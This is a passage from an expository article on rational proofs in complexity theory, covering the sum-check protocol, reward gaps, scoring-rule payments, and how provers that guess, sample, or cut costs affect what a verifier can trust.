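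This leaves a gap, since k rounds are enough for level k and might reach as far as level 2k + 1. Musatov and Potapov leave open whether the two hierarchies match level by level, but they show that a match would be surprising. Any problem that a polynomial-time machine can decide by asking any number of k-round questions can also be decided by a single k-round rational proof. Nobody knows whether the levels of the counting hierarchy have this property. If PP had it, PP would contain the whole polynomial hierarchy, and whether it does is a long-standing open problem.

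Additional paid rounds probably add power. Musatov and Potapov prove that if k + 1 rounds could settle no more questions than k rounds, the counting hierarchy would collapse to level 2k + 1. For ordinary interactive proofs, by contrast, Babai and Moran's result reduces any constant number of rounds to two messages.

### The sum-check protocol

When the number of rounds may grow with the input, the verifier can check a count of satisfying assignments without relying on the prover's motives. It uses the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990. The protocol checks the sum of a polynomial over all assignments of 0 and 1 to its variables, and the count can be written as such a sum.

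To turn a formula into a polynomial, write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then replace "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The formula "a or b" becomes

g(a, b) = a + b − ab.

This polynomial equals 1 at the three satisfying assignments and 0 at the fourth, so its four values add up to the count, 3. Unlike the formula, it also has a value when a is 5 and b is 3. The verifier uses these extra points to catch lies. Two formulas with 100 variables may differ at only one assignment out of 2^100, which random testing would almost never find. Lecture notes from Georgetown University compare the polynomial to an error-correcting code, because two different polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere.

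Suppose the prover claims that the count is 3. Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. An honest exchange might go as follows:

1. The prover adds up the values of g over b = 0 and b = 1 while leaving a as a variable. It sends the result, g₁(a) = a + 1.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. It picks a random value for a, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 6.
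3. The prover fixes a = 5 and sends g₂(b) = 5 − 4b, which is g(5, b).
4. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6. It picks a random value for b, say 3, and computes g₂(3) = −7, which is 94 modulo 101.
5. The verifier works out g(5, 3) itself. It gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which matches, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 4. The honest polynomial a + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The verifier picks a = 5 and gets 11, where the true value is 6. The prover must now defend this second false claim. It can send 5 + b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The verifier picks b = 3 and gets 8, but it calculates g(5, 3) itself and gets 94, so it rejects.

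The prover passed both intermediate checks, but each time it had to replace one false claim with another. It would have gone undetected only if the verifier had picked a point where the false line and the true line cross. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, or about 2 per cent over both. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) proves that, in general, the chance is at most md/|F| for a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can pick from.

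For a large formula, the two parties use a much larger prime than 101. It must exceed the number of assignments, or different counts could leave the same remainder. With 100 variables, a prime above 2^100 and a degree of at most 1,000 in each variable, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10^−25. In each of the 100 rounds, the verifier reads a short polynomial and checks one sum. At the end, it evaluates the formula's polynomial at a single point.

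The prover does much more work. In the first round it adds up about 2^99 terms for each value it sends, in the second about 2^98, and so on. According to Georgetown University's notes, this series shrinks so quickly that the total stays close to 2^100 when the degree is small. Producing the proof by this direct method therefore takes about as much work as counting by brute force.

### Many rounds and PSPACE

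Adi Shamir extended the method from counting to every question in PSPACE. The standard example is a formula whose variables alternate between "there is" and "for every". The polynomial for "for every" multiplies the values at 0 and 1, and the polynomial for "there is" combines them in the same way as "or". Each step can double the degree, so after many variables the prover's messages would be too long to send. The protocol therefore includes extra rounds that replace powers such as x² with x, which has the same values at 0 and 1.

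Azar and Micali turn these proofs into rational ones by paying 1 for a proof that the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The prover first says whether the answer is yes or no and then proves that claim. It can always earn the payment if the claim is true and almost never does if the claim is false, so rational proofs with polynomially many rounds exist for every problem in PSPACE.

Such proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE either. A machine with polynomial memory can find the prover's best message at any point by trying every message, every sequence of later coin tosses and every continuation, one at a time, reusing the same memory. This can take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory. The calculation is the same backward induction as before. With a fixed number of rounds, it stays within a fixed level of the counting hierarchy. If the number of rounds grows with the input, so does the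 number of levels, and the argument no longer places the question inside the hierarchy.

Most theorists expect the counting hierarchy to be smaller than PSPACE. If it is, an ordinary proof with many rounds can settle questions that no payment rule can settle in a constant number of rounds.

The many-round sum-check protocol does not rely on the reward to ensure a correct count, because the verifier's checks would almost certainly reject a wrong one from any prover. A competitor who could succeed in bribing the prover to give a wrong count in the one-message protocol would therefore almost certainly fail here, but could still pay the prover to withhold the right count.

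The reward also no longer has to depend on how wrong an answer is. Under Brier's rule, a prover whose count is off by one loses almost nothing on average when the formula is large, whereas with the sum-check protocol and a fixed payment, it loses almost the whole payment for any wrong count. A fixed payment also removes the incentive to lie early. Every honest answer earns the same amount, so the prover gains nothing by steering the verifier to a different question, and the verifier doesn't need discounts.

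The reward still gives the prover a reason to take part, which an interactive proof alone does not. Azar describes a verifier that pays a thousand dollars for a convincing proof and nothing otherwise. The payment also gives the prover a reason to choose the true claim when it could argue for either side, so the verifier can expect an answer rather than just a rejection.

This security requires a longer exchange, with 100 rounds for a formula with 100 variables instead of a single message. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* shows when and how a rational protocol can be turned into an ordinary proof.

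## How much a wrong answer costs the prover

A strictly rational prover always prefers a higher expected reward, so under Brier's rule even the tiny expected loss from a small miscount deters it. But a real company might ignore a loss of a billionth of a cent. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Jing Chen, Samuel McCauley and Shikha Singh warn that a prover facing a small loss may "get lazy" and send a default answer. The verifier therefore has to assume more about the prover's rationality when the loss is smaller.

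### Reward gap and budget

The reward gap of a protocol is the least a prover can expect to lose by causing a wrong answer, with the largest possible payment fixed at 1. For each input, this minimum loss is the prover's best expected reward minus the most it can expect from any strategy that leads to a wrong answer. The reward gap for a given input length is the smallest of these differences over all inputs of that length. If the verifier's budget, its largest possible payment, is B dollars, a wrong answer costs the prover at least B times the reward gap in expectation.

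Comparing protocols requires a fixed payment scale, because multiplying every payment by a million also multiplies every loss by a million. A gap that shrinks as 1/n² would look constant if the budget grew as n².

Papers usually call this quantity the utility gap and state it as a reciprocal. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, a protocol has utility gap u if a wrong answer costs the prover at least 1/u. A utility gap of 100 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.01, so a smaller utility gap is a stronger guarantee.

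Researchers have also disagreed about which deviations should reduce the prover's pay. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Azar and Micali first required a large loss for any departure from the best strategy, even one that left the verifier with the correct answer. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald pointed out that this was too strict, and that even Azar and Micali's own protocol failed to meet it. They instead required a noticeable loss in expected pay only for strategies with a noticeable chance of producing a wrong answer. Chen, McCauley and Singh require a loss only for strategies that misreport the final answer, which is the error the verifier cares about.

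A rational proof with a polynomial-time verifier always has some gap, because any two different average payments differ by at least a minimum amount, which Musatov and Potapov use to set discounts. But that minimum is exponentially small, and for exact counting the actual gap is exponentially small too.

### The last unit of a count

In the one-message protocol for #SAT, where payments run from 0 to 2, miscounting by one costs the prover 2/4^n on average. For a formula with 50 variables, this is about 1.6 × 10^−30. To make the loss one dollar, the verifier would have to multiply all payments by about 6 × 10^29. The largest payment would then be about 1.3 × 10^30 dollars, or about 10^16 times the annual output of the world economy.

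An honest prover earns at least 1.5 out of 2 on average under Brier's rule, so the verifier would expect to pay at least three quarters of this maximum. Subtracting a constant from every payment would lower the bill without changing the incentives, but the prover would then sometimes owe a fine of a similar size.

On the standard scale, where the largest payment is 1, the reward gap is 4^−n for n variables. For the smallest error to cost the prover a dollar, the largest payment must therefore be 4^n dollars, which is about a million dollars for only 10 variables.

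A prover that misstates the share of satisfying assignments by ε loses a fraction ε² of the budget. With a budget of 10,000 dollars, an error of one percentage point costs one dollar. But the verifier could estimate the share to within about one percentage point by testing 10,000 random assignments itself. An affordable budget therefore gives the prover a strong incentive to be accurate only in the leading digits of the share, which the verifier could find without the prover.

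A yes-or-no question about the count allows a larger gap. In the one-bit protocol for majority questions, the wrong answer costs the prover |2p − 1|, where p is the true share. When p is as close to 1/2 as it can be after the adjustment that rules out ties, this loss is about 2^−n, roughly the square root of the gap for counting. With 50 variables, the verifier would still need about 10^15 dollars to make every wrong answer cost the prover at least one dollar.

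### Half for "no", one for "yes"

The gap can be large when one of the two possible answers has a certificate. Suppose a chip designer has simplified a circuit and wants to know whether its output ever differs from the original's. A formula can describe the inputs on which the two outputs differ. If the formula is satisfiable, any satisfying assignment is such an input. If it is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent, but nobody knows a general way to prove this with a short certificate.

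The designer can pay for the answer as follows:

- If the prover says that the formula is unsatisfiable, it receives 1/2.
- If the prover says that the formula is satisfiable and sends an assignment that satisfies it, it receives 1.
- If the prover says that the formula is satisfiable but sends no such assignment, it receives 0.

When the formula is satisfiable, a prover that can find a satisfying assignment earns 1 by sending it and 1/2 by denying that one exists. When the formula is unsatisfiable, the prover earns 1/2 by telling the truth and 0 by lying, because no assignment can earn 1. A wrong answer costs the prover 1/2 in both cases, so the reward gap is 1/2 however long the formula is. With a budget of two dollars, every wrong answer costs one dollar.

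The designer can believe the answer "unsatisfiable" because a capable prover would have claimed the larger payment if it could. This inference depends on the prover's ability, because a prover that cannot find a satisfying assignment also does best to say that there is none.

For the same question, the prover's loss from a wrong answer depends greatly on the protocol. Suppose exactly one of the 2^50 assignments to a formula with 50 variables satisfies it. Under Brier's rule, a prover that hides this assignment by reporting a count of 0 loses 1.6 × 10^−30. Under the half-or-one rule, a prover that hides it loses half of the largest payment.

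*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* and *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* both present a more general form of the rule, with an interactive proof in place of the certificate. The prover receives 1/2 for "no". If it says "yes", the verifier runs the proof and pays 1 if the proof accepts and 0 if it rejects. In both papers, the proof accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, so a false "yes" earns at most 1/3 on average and costs the prover at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If "no" paid 2/3 instead, a false "yes" and a false "no" would each cost at least 1/3.

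The fixed payment for "no" also means the verifier doesn't need a second proof system for the opposite claim. In the earlier test, a prover shows that y is not a square modulo x by telling random squares apart from random squares multiplied by y. A verifier that pays 1 for passing this test and 1/2 for the answer "y is a square" learns the truth either way. If y is a square, a prover that claims otherwise passes with probability only 2^−n, so its expected payment is almost 1/2 lower than if it had answered truthfully.

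### Several questions at once

Some problems reduce to a list of parallel, or non-adaptive, NP questions, which the verifier can write down before it receives any answers. For example, suppose the problem is to decide whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network of 1,000 people has an odd number of members. For each i from 1 to 1,000, the verifier asks whether some group of at least i people all know one another. The certificate for a "yes" is the group itself.

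In the protocol from *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, the prover sends its final answer, an answer to every question on the list, and a certificate for each "yes". The verifier works out the final answer implied by the individual answers. If this differs from the prover's final answer, the verifier fines the prover 1, although paying nothing would be enough. Otherwise, it pays the prover the average of the half-or-one payments.

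Suppose the largest group has 31 members. An honest prover earns 1 on the first 31 questions and 1/2 on the other 969, an average of 0.5155. To make the verifier believe that the largest group has 30 members, the prover must answer "no" to question 31, which lowers its average by 1/2,000, to 0.515. With k questions, a wrong final answer requires either a mismatch, which costs at least 1/2, or at least one wrong individual answer, each of which costs 1/(2k). The verifier needs no discounts because the questions are fixed in advance.

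The gap shrinks as the list grows. Chen, McCauley and Singh prove that this is unavoidable for one-message protocols whose verifier uses memory and a number of coin tosses proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With a reward gap of 1/k, these protocols can solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve by asking a number of parallel NP questions proportional to k. A constant gap corresponds to a constant number of questions, and a gap that shrinks polynomially corresponds to polynomially many.

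A large gap limits a protocol's power. The proof divides the range of possible average payments into short intervals. If the gap is 1/10, the machine divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals of width 1/20. For each interval, it asks whether any message earns an average payment in that interval, and whether any such message carries the answer "yes". The prover's best message is in the highest interval that contains a message. Any message with the wrong answer earns at least 1/10 less, so it must fall into a lower interval. Every message in the highest nonempty interval therefore gives the correct answer, and the machine can determine that answer from the 40 replies.

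These are NP questions because a verifier with so few coin tosses has only polynomially many coin sequences. Anyone who holds a message can try them all and compute the message's average payment exactly. With 50 coin tosses per test, as in counting for 50 variables, this would take 2^50 runs.

The table compares the protocols. The last column gives the budget at which any wrong answer costs the prover at least one dollar, for a formula with 50 variables or, in the fourth row, a list of 1,000 questions.

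| Question and protocol | Reward gap | Budget for a one-dollar loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, one message, Brier's rule | 4^−n | about 1.3 × 10^30 dollars |
| At least half of the assignments? One bit and one random test | about 2^−n | about 10^15 dollars |
| Satisfiable or not? Half-or-one rule | 1/2 | 2 dollars |
| k parallel NP questions, half-or-one rule | 1/(2k) | 2,000 dollars |
| Exact count, many rounds, sum-check with a fixed payment | almost 1 | just over 1 dollar |

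A large gap can have other drawbacks. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* gives two protocols, each with two cooperating provers, for the much harder class NEXP, which contains questions with exponentially long certificates. One has a constant gap but relies on an elaborate classical proof. The other uses Brier's rule and requires only linear work from the verifier on the standard problem of the class, but its gap is exponentially small. It is an open question whether a single protocol can combine the large gap with the light workload.

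### Why counting resists a large gap

A cleverer payment rule almost certainly cannot make a wrong count expensive for the prover in a one-message protocol. This follows from standard results, though the papers on rational proofs do not appear to state it directly.

Suppose that a one-message protocol for #SAT had a reward gap g no smaller than 1 divided by some polynomial in the length of the formula. Let ℓ be the greatest number of bits in a message. The average payment for a message may be hard to compute exactly, because the verifier can toss polynomially many coins and there are exponentially many possible results. But with a gap this large, an estimate is good enough, and a machine with access to a solver for NP problems could find the count without the prover:

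1. The machine draws N random coin sequences, where N = 8(ℓ + 5)/g². For any message, it can now compute the average payment over these N sequences. N is polynomial in the length of the formula, so this takes polynomial time.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, the estimate for any one message is wrong by more than g/4 with probability at most 2e^(−Ng²/8). There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) messages. Adding up their error probabilities shows that, with probability above 97 per cent, the same N sequences give an estimate within g/4 for every message at once.
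3. The machine searches for the message with the highest estimate. This is an NP optimisation problem, so the machine can solve it by binary search with the help of the NP solver.
4. The message it finds has a true average payment within g/2 of the maximum, since the estimates for this message and for the best one are each off by at most g/4. Any message that leads to a wrong count earns at least g less than the maximum. The machine has therefore found a message that leads to the correct count.

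A count for 50 variables fits into 51 bits. If the gap were 0.01, about 4.5 million coin sequences would be enough. The actual gap of Brier's protocol is 2^−100, for which the same formula gives about 7 × 10^62 sequences, so the argument is not a problem for that protocol.

Any problem that a randomised polynomial-time machine can decide with an NP solver lies in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. One exact count is enough to decide any question in the hierarchy, so a one-message protocol for #SAT with a large gap would collapse the hierarchy to its third level. A one-message protocol with a large gap for all majority questions would do the same, because a machine can use the answers to find an exact count by binary search.

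A published result also supports this. Musatov and Potapov report that Azar and Micali used rational proofs with a polynomial budget to characterise the class P^||MA. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time machine can decide using parallel queries, where each query is a question whose "yes" answers have one-message classical proofs. The class is within the polynomial hierarchy, while exact counting is thought to be outside it.

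The obstacle also appears to remain if the prover and verifier exchange any constant number of messages. With a large gap, it is enough to test whether the prover's best average payment exceeds a given level by a noticeable margin. Repeating the protocol turns this test into an ordinary interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, and Babai and Moran's reduction places it in the polynomial hierarchy. The argument does not apply to the sum-check protocol, because its number of rounds grows with the number of variables. A customer who wants an exact count and a heavy penalty for errors will probably have to accept the longer exchange.

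### From payments to verdicts

A verifier can replace a variable payment with a lottery that pays either 1 or nothing, without changing the prover's incentives. In Musatov and Potapov's method, the verifier computes the payment R that it would have made and writes it in binary. It then picks the i-th digit after the point with probability 2^−i and pays that digit. If R is 0.75, or 0.11 in binary, it pays 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4. In general, it pays 1 with probability exactly R, so each message has the same expected reward as before.

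Chen, McCauley and Singh use a version with a fixed number of extra coins. To convert a protocol with a reward gap of 0.01, the verifier rounds the payment up to a multiple of 1/256 and tosses eight coins to decide whether to pay. Rounding adds less than 0.005 to any expected payment, so at least half of the gap survives. (Their lemma gives the general bound on the change as γ/2, where γ is the utility gap, but the proof gives 1/(2γ).)

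When all payments are 1 or 0, the verifier can treat 1 as "accept" and 0 as "reject", so the prover's expected reward is the probability that the verifier accepts. For any one input, the reward gap is the probability of acceptance after the best honest reply minus the probability after the best dishonest one. This resembles the difference between completeness and soundness in an interactive proof, but it is a weaker property because it only compares replies about the same input. An interactive proof must separate all true claims from all false ones by a single standard.

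A simple example shows the difference. Take a formula that about 40 per cent of all assignments satisfy, and its negation, which about 60 per cent satisfy. The correct answers to the majority question are "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Under Brier's rule, an honest prover earns

1.5 + 2(0.4 − 0.5)² = 1.5 + 2(0.6 − 0.5)² = 1.52

in both cases. After halving the payments to fit the scale from 0 to 1, the verifier accepts with probability 0.76 in both cases. It could repeat the protocol a million times and still could not tell from the number of acceptances which formula it had been given.

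The prover still has a good reason to tell the truth about each formula. If the true share is 0.4 and it reports 0.6, its expected payment falls from 1.52 to 1.44. Only the prover can compare these two amounts, because the verifier does not know the true share. The verifier also cannot tell from the 1.52 alone whether the share is above or below one half.

Chen, McCauley and Singh prove that a rational proof can be turned into an ordinary one if a rational prover earns sufficiently more on inputs whose answer is "yes" than on inputs whose answer is "no". For every input length, the lowest expected payment it earns on a "yes" input must exceed the highest it earns on a "no" input by at least 1 divided by a polynomial. The ordinary proof's verifier ignores the prover's stated answer and accepts when the payment is 1.

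Repetition then makes the verdict reliable. If the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 0.6 and false ones with probability at most 0.5, it can run the protocol 1,000 times and accept the claim if more than 550 runs accept. It will be wrong about once in a thousand cases. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the two probabilities, so an exponentially small difference would be useless. The verifier can run the repetitions in parallel to avoid adding rounds.

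The half-or-one protocol meets the condition for the claim that a formula is satisfiable. A rational prover earns 1 if the claim is true and 1/2 if it is false. The converted verifier therefore accepts every satisfiable formula with certainty and any unsatisfiable one with probability at most 1/2. After 20 repetitions, the chance of accepting a false claim every time is below one in a million. The conversion adds no new ability to verify such claims, since a satisfying assignment already proves that a formula is satisfiable.

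The condition fails for the opposite claim, that a formula is unsatisfiable. The prover earns only 1/2 when this claim is true and 1 when it is false, so acceptance would be evidence against the claim. Probably no other one-message protocol meets the condition for every unsatisfiable formula, because the conversion would then produce a one-message classical proof of unsatisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The half-or-one protocol's large reward gap gives a capable prover a strong reason to answer correctly, but a verifier that doubts the prover's motives cannot turn the prover's "no" into a proof.

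## Provers that guess, sample or give up

So far the prover has had unlimited computing power at no cost. A real server pays for machines and electricity, so even with a large reward gap, it will compare what a correct answer adds to its payment with what that answer costs to compute. Azar imagines a prover that spends one dollar on every step of computation. If the payment does not cover a long calculation, the prover may profit more by sending a default answer such as 0, which costs it nothing.

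### Guessing half

Under Brier's rule for counting, a prover that always reports that half of all assignments satisfy the formula receives exactly 1.5 out of a possible 2, whether or not the verifier's test assignment satisfies it. This prover doesn't need to read the formula. If the true share is p, counting the assignments and reporting p raises the average reward by only 2(p − ½)², which is 0.02 if p is 40 per cent and never more than 0.5.

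The bonus for counting is close to 0.5 only when almost all assignments satisfy the formula or almost none do, and an experienced prover can earn most of it by guessing. If a customer's formulas usually have very few satisfying assignments, the prover can report 0 every time. When one assignment in a thousand satisfies the formula, reporting 0 loses 2 × 0.001², or 0.000002.

The verifier learns nothing about the formula from a prover that always reports one half. The verifier could reduce the payment for that guess to zero by subtracting 1.5 from every payment. But in the earlier example with 5 satisfying assignments out of 8, an honest prover would then receive 0.21875 five times out of eight and pay a fine of 0.28125 the other three times.

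### Sampling instead of counting

A more diligent prover tests m random assignments and scales the share that satisfy the formula up to a count. Its estimate of the share is right on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Under Brier's rule the expected loss is twice the squared error, so the sampler loses on average

2p(1 − p)/m.

The loss is greatest when p = ½, where it equals 1/(2m). With 10,000 tests, the sampler loses at most 0.00005, however long the formula is.

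The verifier learns only as much from this prover as it could have found by running 10,000 tests itself. After about the first two digits, the reported count is noise.

Accuracy improves slowly as payments rise. If payments are in dollars and a billion tests cost one dollar, a sampling prover that maximizes its profit keeps testing until another test costs more than it adds to the expected payment. For p = ½, it stops after m tests, where 1/(2m²) = 10^−9, so m is about 22,000. If the verifier multiplies every payment by a million, the prover runs only a thousand times as many tests and finds the share to within about 0.02 percentage points. A brute-force count for 100 variables would cost the prover about 10^21 dollars.

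Fines do not stop the sampler either. If a long formula has a true share of 5/8 and the verifier subtracts 1.5 from every payment, the honest prover earns 0.03125 on average, and a sampler that runs 10,000 tests still earns more than 99.8 per cent of that.

The one-bit protocol for majority questions has the same weakness. Sampling gives a reliable answer when the share is far from one half, and a wrong answer costs little when the share is close to one half. With 10,000 tests, the sampler's average loss never exceeds about 0.002.

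### Searching and finding nothing

The half-or-one rule for satisfiability has a large reward gap, but "no" earns ½ without any work. A prover that says "no" after searching for a week and finding nothing receives the same ½ as one that never searched or one that knows no satisfying assignment exists.

The verifier learns from this "no" only that the prover has not produced an assignment. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose the chip designer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the simplified circuit matches the original. If the prover's search would find an existing difference 90 per cent of the time, an honest "no" raises the probability of a match to about 91 per cent. If the search would find an existing difference only half the time, the probability rises to about 67 per cent.

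The reward gap does not capture this failure, because it measures the loss relative to a best strategy that the prover cannot carry out. A larger budget may make a longer search worthwhile, but only if the prover expects to find something. If s is the probability that an assignment exists and the search finds it, searching adds s/2 times the budget to the expected payment. With a budget of 1,000 dollars and s = 1 per cent, a search is worth five dollars. If searching would cost the prover more than that, its best strategy is to say "no" at once. The incentive to search is therefore weakest for formulas that are almost certainly unsatisfiable, where the designer is relying on the "no".

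Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, study payments that are meant to make a prover look for a certificate before it replies. They argue that no meaningful guarantee of this kind is possible when the claim is false. There is then no certificate to find, and the prover can only run the protocol and take whatever small reward it offers. When the claim is true, they want two conditions to hold:

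- For a prover that can afford the search, finding a certificate and using it must bring more profit than running the protocol without one.
- For a prover that cannot afford the search, running the protocol without a certificate must lose money, so that it stays away.

The half-or-one rule breaks the second condition, because a prover can answer "no" without doing any work and still earn ½. Campanelli and colleagues suggest making participation take effort, for example by requiring every prover to solve a computational puzzle, though they offer this only as a heuristic. The verifier cannot just stop paying for "no", because a prover with an unsatisfiable formula would then have no reason to report it.

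Allowing the reply "I don't know" does not help by itself. The verifier cannot check a "no", so it would have to pay a fixed sum for "no" and another for "I don't know", and every prover without an assignment would choose whichever paid more. The verifier could mix in formulas for which it secretly knows a satisfying assignment, and pay nothing for a "no" to those. A prover that doubts its search might then prefer a small, certain payment for "I don't know". The planted formulas would have to be as hard as the real ones, because otherwise the verifier would be measuring the prover's ability to solve easier formulas.

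### Paying for effort

For a single question, the verifier can make honest work worthwhile by raising all the payments. Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, define the prover's profit as its reward minus its computing cost. If a correct answer costs C to compute and a wrong one loses the prover at least Δ in reward, multiplying every payment by C/Δ makes the loss at least as large as anything the prover could save by doing less work.

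The multiplier can be very large even for easy tasks. In one of their examples, the prover counts the ones in a list of n bits, and the verifier looks at one random bit and pays by Brier's rule. A wrong count loses the prover at least 2/n² in expectation. If the list has 1,000 bits and reading each one costs the prover one cent, the whole task costs ten dollars, but the multiplier is five million and the largest payment is ten million dollars.

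Even this budget doesn't rule out shortcuts that usually give the right answer. If a free shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time and otherwise off by one, a prover who uses it loses 50 cents on average but saves ten dollars. The verifier would have to pay twenty times as much to deter this.

### Many quick answers

Raising the payments also fails when there is a queue of tasks. Campanelli and Gennaro first made this objection in 2015, with volunteer computing in mind. In projects such as SETI@Home, participants earn reward points for the tasks their computers complete. A participant has limited computing time, and a wrong answer usually takes much less of it than a right one.

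Suppose a correct count costs the prover 10 dollars and a guess costs 10 cents. The verifier pays by Brier's rule, with a largest payment of 200 dollars, and the true share is 90 per cent for every formula. An honest answer earns 182 dollars on average, and a guess of one half earns 150. On a single task, honesty yields the larger profit, 172 dollars against 149.90. But a prover with 10 dollars' worth of computing time and a long queue of tasks can earn either 182 dollars from one correct answer or 15,000 from 100 guesses. Doubling every payment doubles both totals, so guessing stays just as attractive.

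Campanelli and Gennaro therefore propose a stronger requirement, sequential composability, which ties the reward to the work. It considers a cheating prover that gives k answers for no more than the honest cost of one answer. If k is at most some limit K, the cheating prover's total reward must not exceed the honest reward for one answer by more than a small amount ε:

R̃(x₁) + … + R̃(x_k) − R(x) ≤ ε whenever C̃(x₁) + … + C̃(x_k) ≤ C(x).

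Here R and C are the honest prover's expected reward and its cost, R̃ and C̃ are the cheating prover's, and the x's are the questions.

With an all-or-nothing fee, it is enough that a prover's probability of collecting the fee does not exceed the fraction of the honest cost that it spends, apart from a tiny error. Suppose the fee is 20 dollars and the costs are as before. A guess costs 1 per cent as much as a correct answer, so it may succeed at most 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100 guesses cost 10 dollars and earn 20 dollars on average, the same as one correct answer. If guesses succeeded half the time, those 100 guesses would earn 1,000 dollars on average.

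The definition has to assume that the questions come from some probability distribution, because for any particular question the prover might already have the answer stored or might reuse work from an earlier question. Campanelli and Gennaro also need to assume, as earlier work on outsourced computation does, that a prover that does a fraction γ of the full computation gets the right answer with probability at most about γ.

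Under this assumption, the verifier can meet the requirement by recomputing some of the answers. For example, it could collect answers to 1,000 tasks, recompute one at random and pay for the whole batch only if that answer is correct. A prover that solves 600 tasks and guesses the rest would do about 60 per cent of the work and collect the fee about 60 per cent of the time. The verifier does a thousandth of the total work, but it must be able to solve one task, so the method can't be used for exact counts with 100 variables.

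### Which protocols pass

Campanelli and Gennaro report that all the protocols based on scoring rules, by Azar and Micali and by Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald, fail this test. These protocols reduce the payment only slowly as the prover's report moves away from the truth, so a wrong answer that takes little computation still earns a substantial sum.

The protocols known to be sequentially composable are what Campanelli and Gennaro call weak interactive proofs. The verifier runs some checks and pays a fixed fee if they succeed, but it may accept a false claim with probability as high as 1 − 1/n^k for some constant k. That error rate would make an ordinary proof useless, but it is acceptable in a rational proof because a false claim still lowers the prover's expected fee by a noticeable amount. It is not known whether every sequentially composable protocol must be a weak interactive proof.

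The sum-check protocol with a fixed fee also defeats provers that guess or sample, but the honest prover must still be able to compute the count.

The protocols from 2015 covered only special cases. The 2017 paper gives the first sequentially composable protocol for a general class of problems, those that a program can solve in polynomial time with a limited amount of memory. A configuration is a complete record of the program's state and memory at one moment. For a program that runs for about a million (2^20) steps, the protocol works roughly as follows:

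1. The prover runs the program and sends the final configuration, which contains the answer.
2. It sends the configuration halfway through the run.
3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half of the run, and the prover sends the configuration in the middle of that half. They repeat this until only two neighbouring configurations remain.
4. The verifier checks whether a single step of the program leads from one to the other. It pays the fixed fee if so and nothing otherwise.

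If the final configuration is false, at least one of the two halves of the claimed run contains an invalid step. In each round, the verifier picks a half containing an invalid step with probability at least ½, so after 20 rounds it has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of detecting the error. An honest prover only has to run the program, and the verifier's work grows with the program's memory and the logarithm of its running time.

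The verifier can enlarge a small reward gap, such as one in a million, by repeating the check and paying only if every repetition succeeds. Campanelli and colleagues analyse a related protocol in which r repetitions raise the gap from 1/T to at least 1 − (1 − 1/T)^r for a computation of size T. If T is about a million, the verifier needs about 10,000 repetitions for a gap of 1 per cent.

The proof of sequential composability adds the assumptions that producing t valid steps of the program takes at least t steps of work and that the prover does all its work before the exchange begins. Under these assumptions, a prover that has computed a tenth of the run collects the fee at most about a tenth of the time.

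A prover that computes during the exchange can do much better by making up every configuration until the last round and then working out one valid step. Campanelli and Gennaro say that this almost always succeeds. Even if the final coin toss exposed it half the time, the prover would earn half the fee on average for one step of work, which is far more than the requirement allows.

They suggest two remedies. The verifier can demand immediate replies, so the prover has no time to compute, but over a network the normal delay is probably longer than the prover needs to cheat. Or the prover can commit to all its configurations in advance with a Merkle tree, a short cryptographic digest that lets it reveal individual entries later but not change them. This works only against provers with too little computing power to break the cryptography, so the protocol becomes a rational argument.

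### From the best-paid answer to the correct one

A payment rule guarantees only that the correct answer has the highest expected payment. To conclude that the answer it received is correct, the verifier must also make several assumptions about the prover. Each assumption can fail separately, and each failure needs a different fix.

| Premise | Prover for which it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can find the best-paid reply. | The searcher that misses an existing assignment | Certificates for "yes", and planted questions to measure the prover's ability |
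| Finding that reply is worth its cost. | The guesser and the sampler | For one task, payments large enough to cover the effort; for a queue, a sequentially composable protocol |
| The prover responds to losses as small as the reward gap. | A server that ignores a billionth of a cent | A larger reward gap, for example through repeated checks |
| It judges payments by their average. | A risk-averse prover that prefers a certain 1.5 | A lottery that pays either the full amount or nothing |
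| No outside interest outweighs the payment. | A prover that a competitor has bribed | A loss larger than the bribe, or an interactive proof |

The lottery works because it leaves only two possible payments. Cautious and reckless provers therefore both want to maximize their probability of receiving the larger one, which they do by giving the correct answer.

No single repair can replace all the others. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* uses larger gaps to deal with "imperfectly rational provers", which may overlook small losses. A larger gap does not help a searcher that already wants the higher payment but cannot find the assignment. Certificates and planted questions may show that a prover can answer, but not that it will resist a bribe on the next question. It is also uncertain whether a trained AI model is trying to maximise the payment.

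An interactive proof protects the verifier against most of these failures, but it does not give the prover an ability it lacks. A prover that cannot count the satisfying assignments will fail the sum-check protocol. The verifier then gets no answer, which is still better than using a wrong count.

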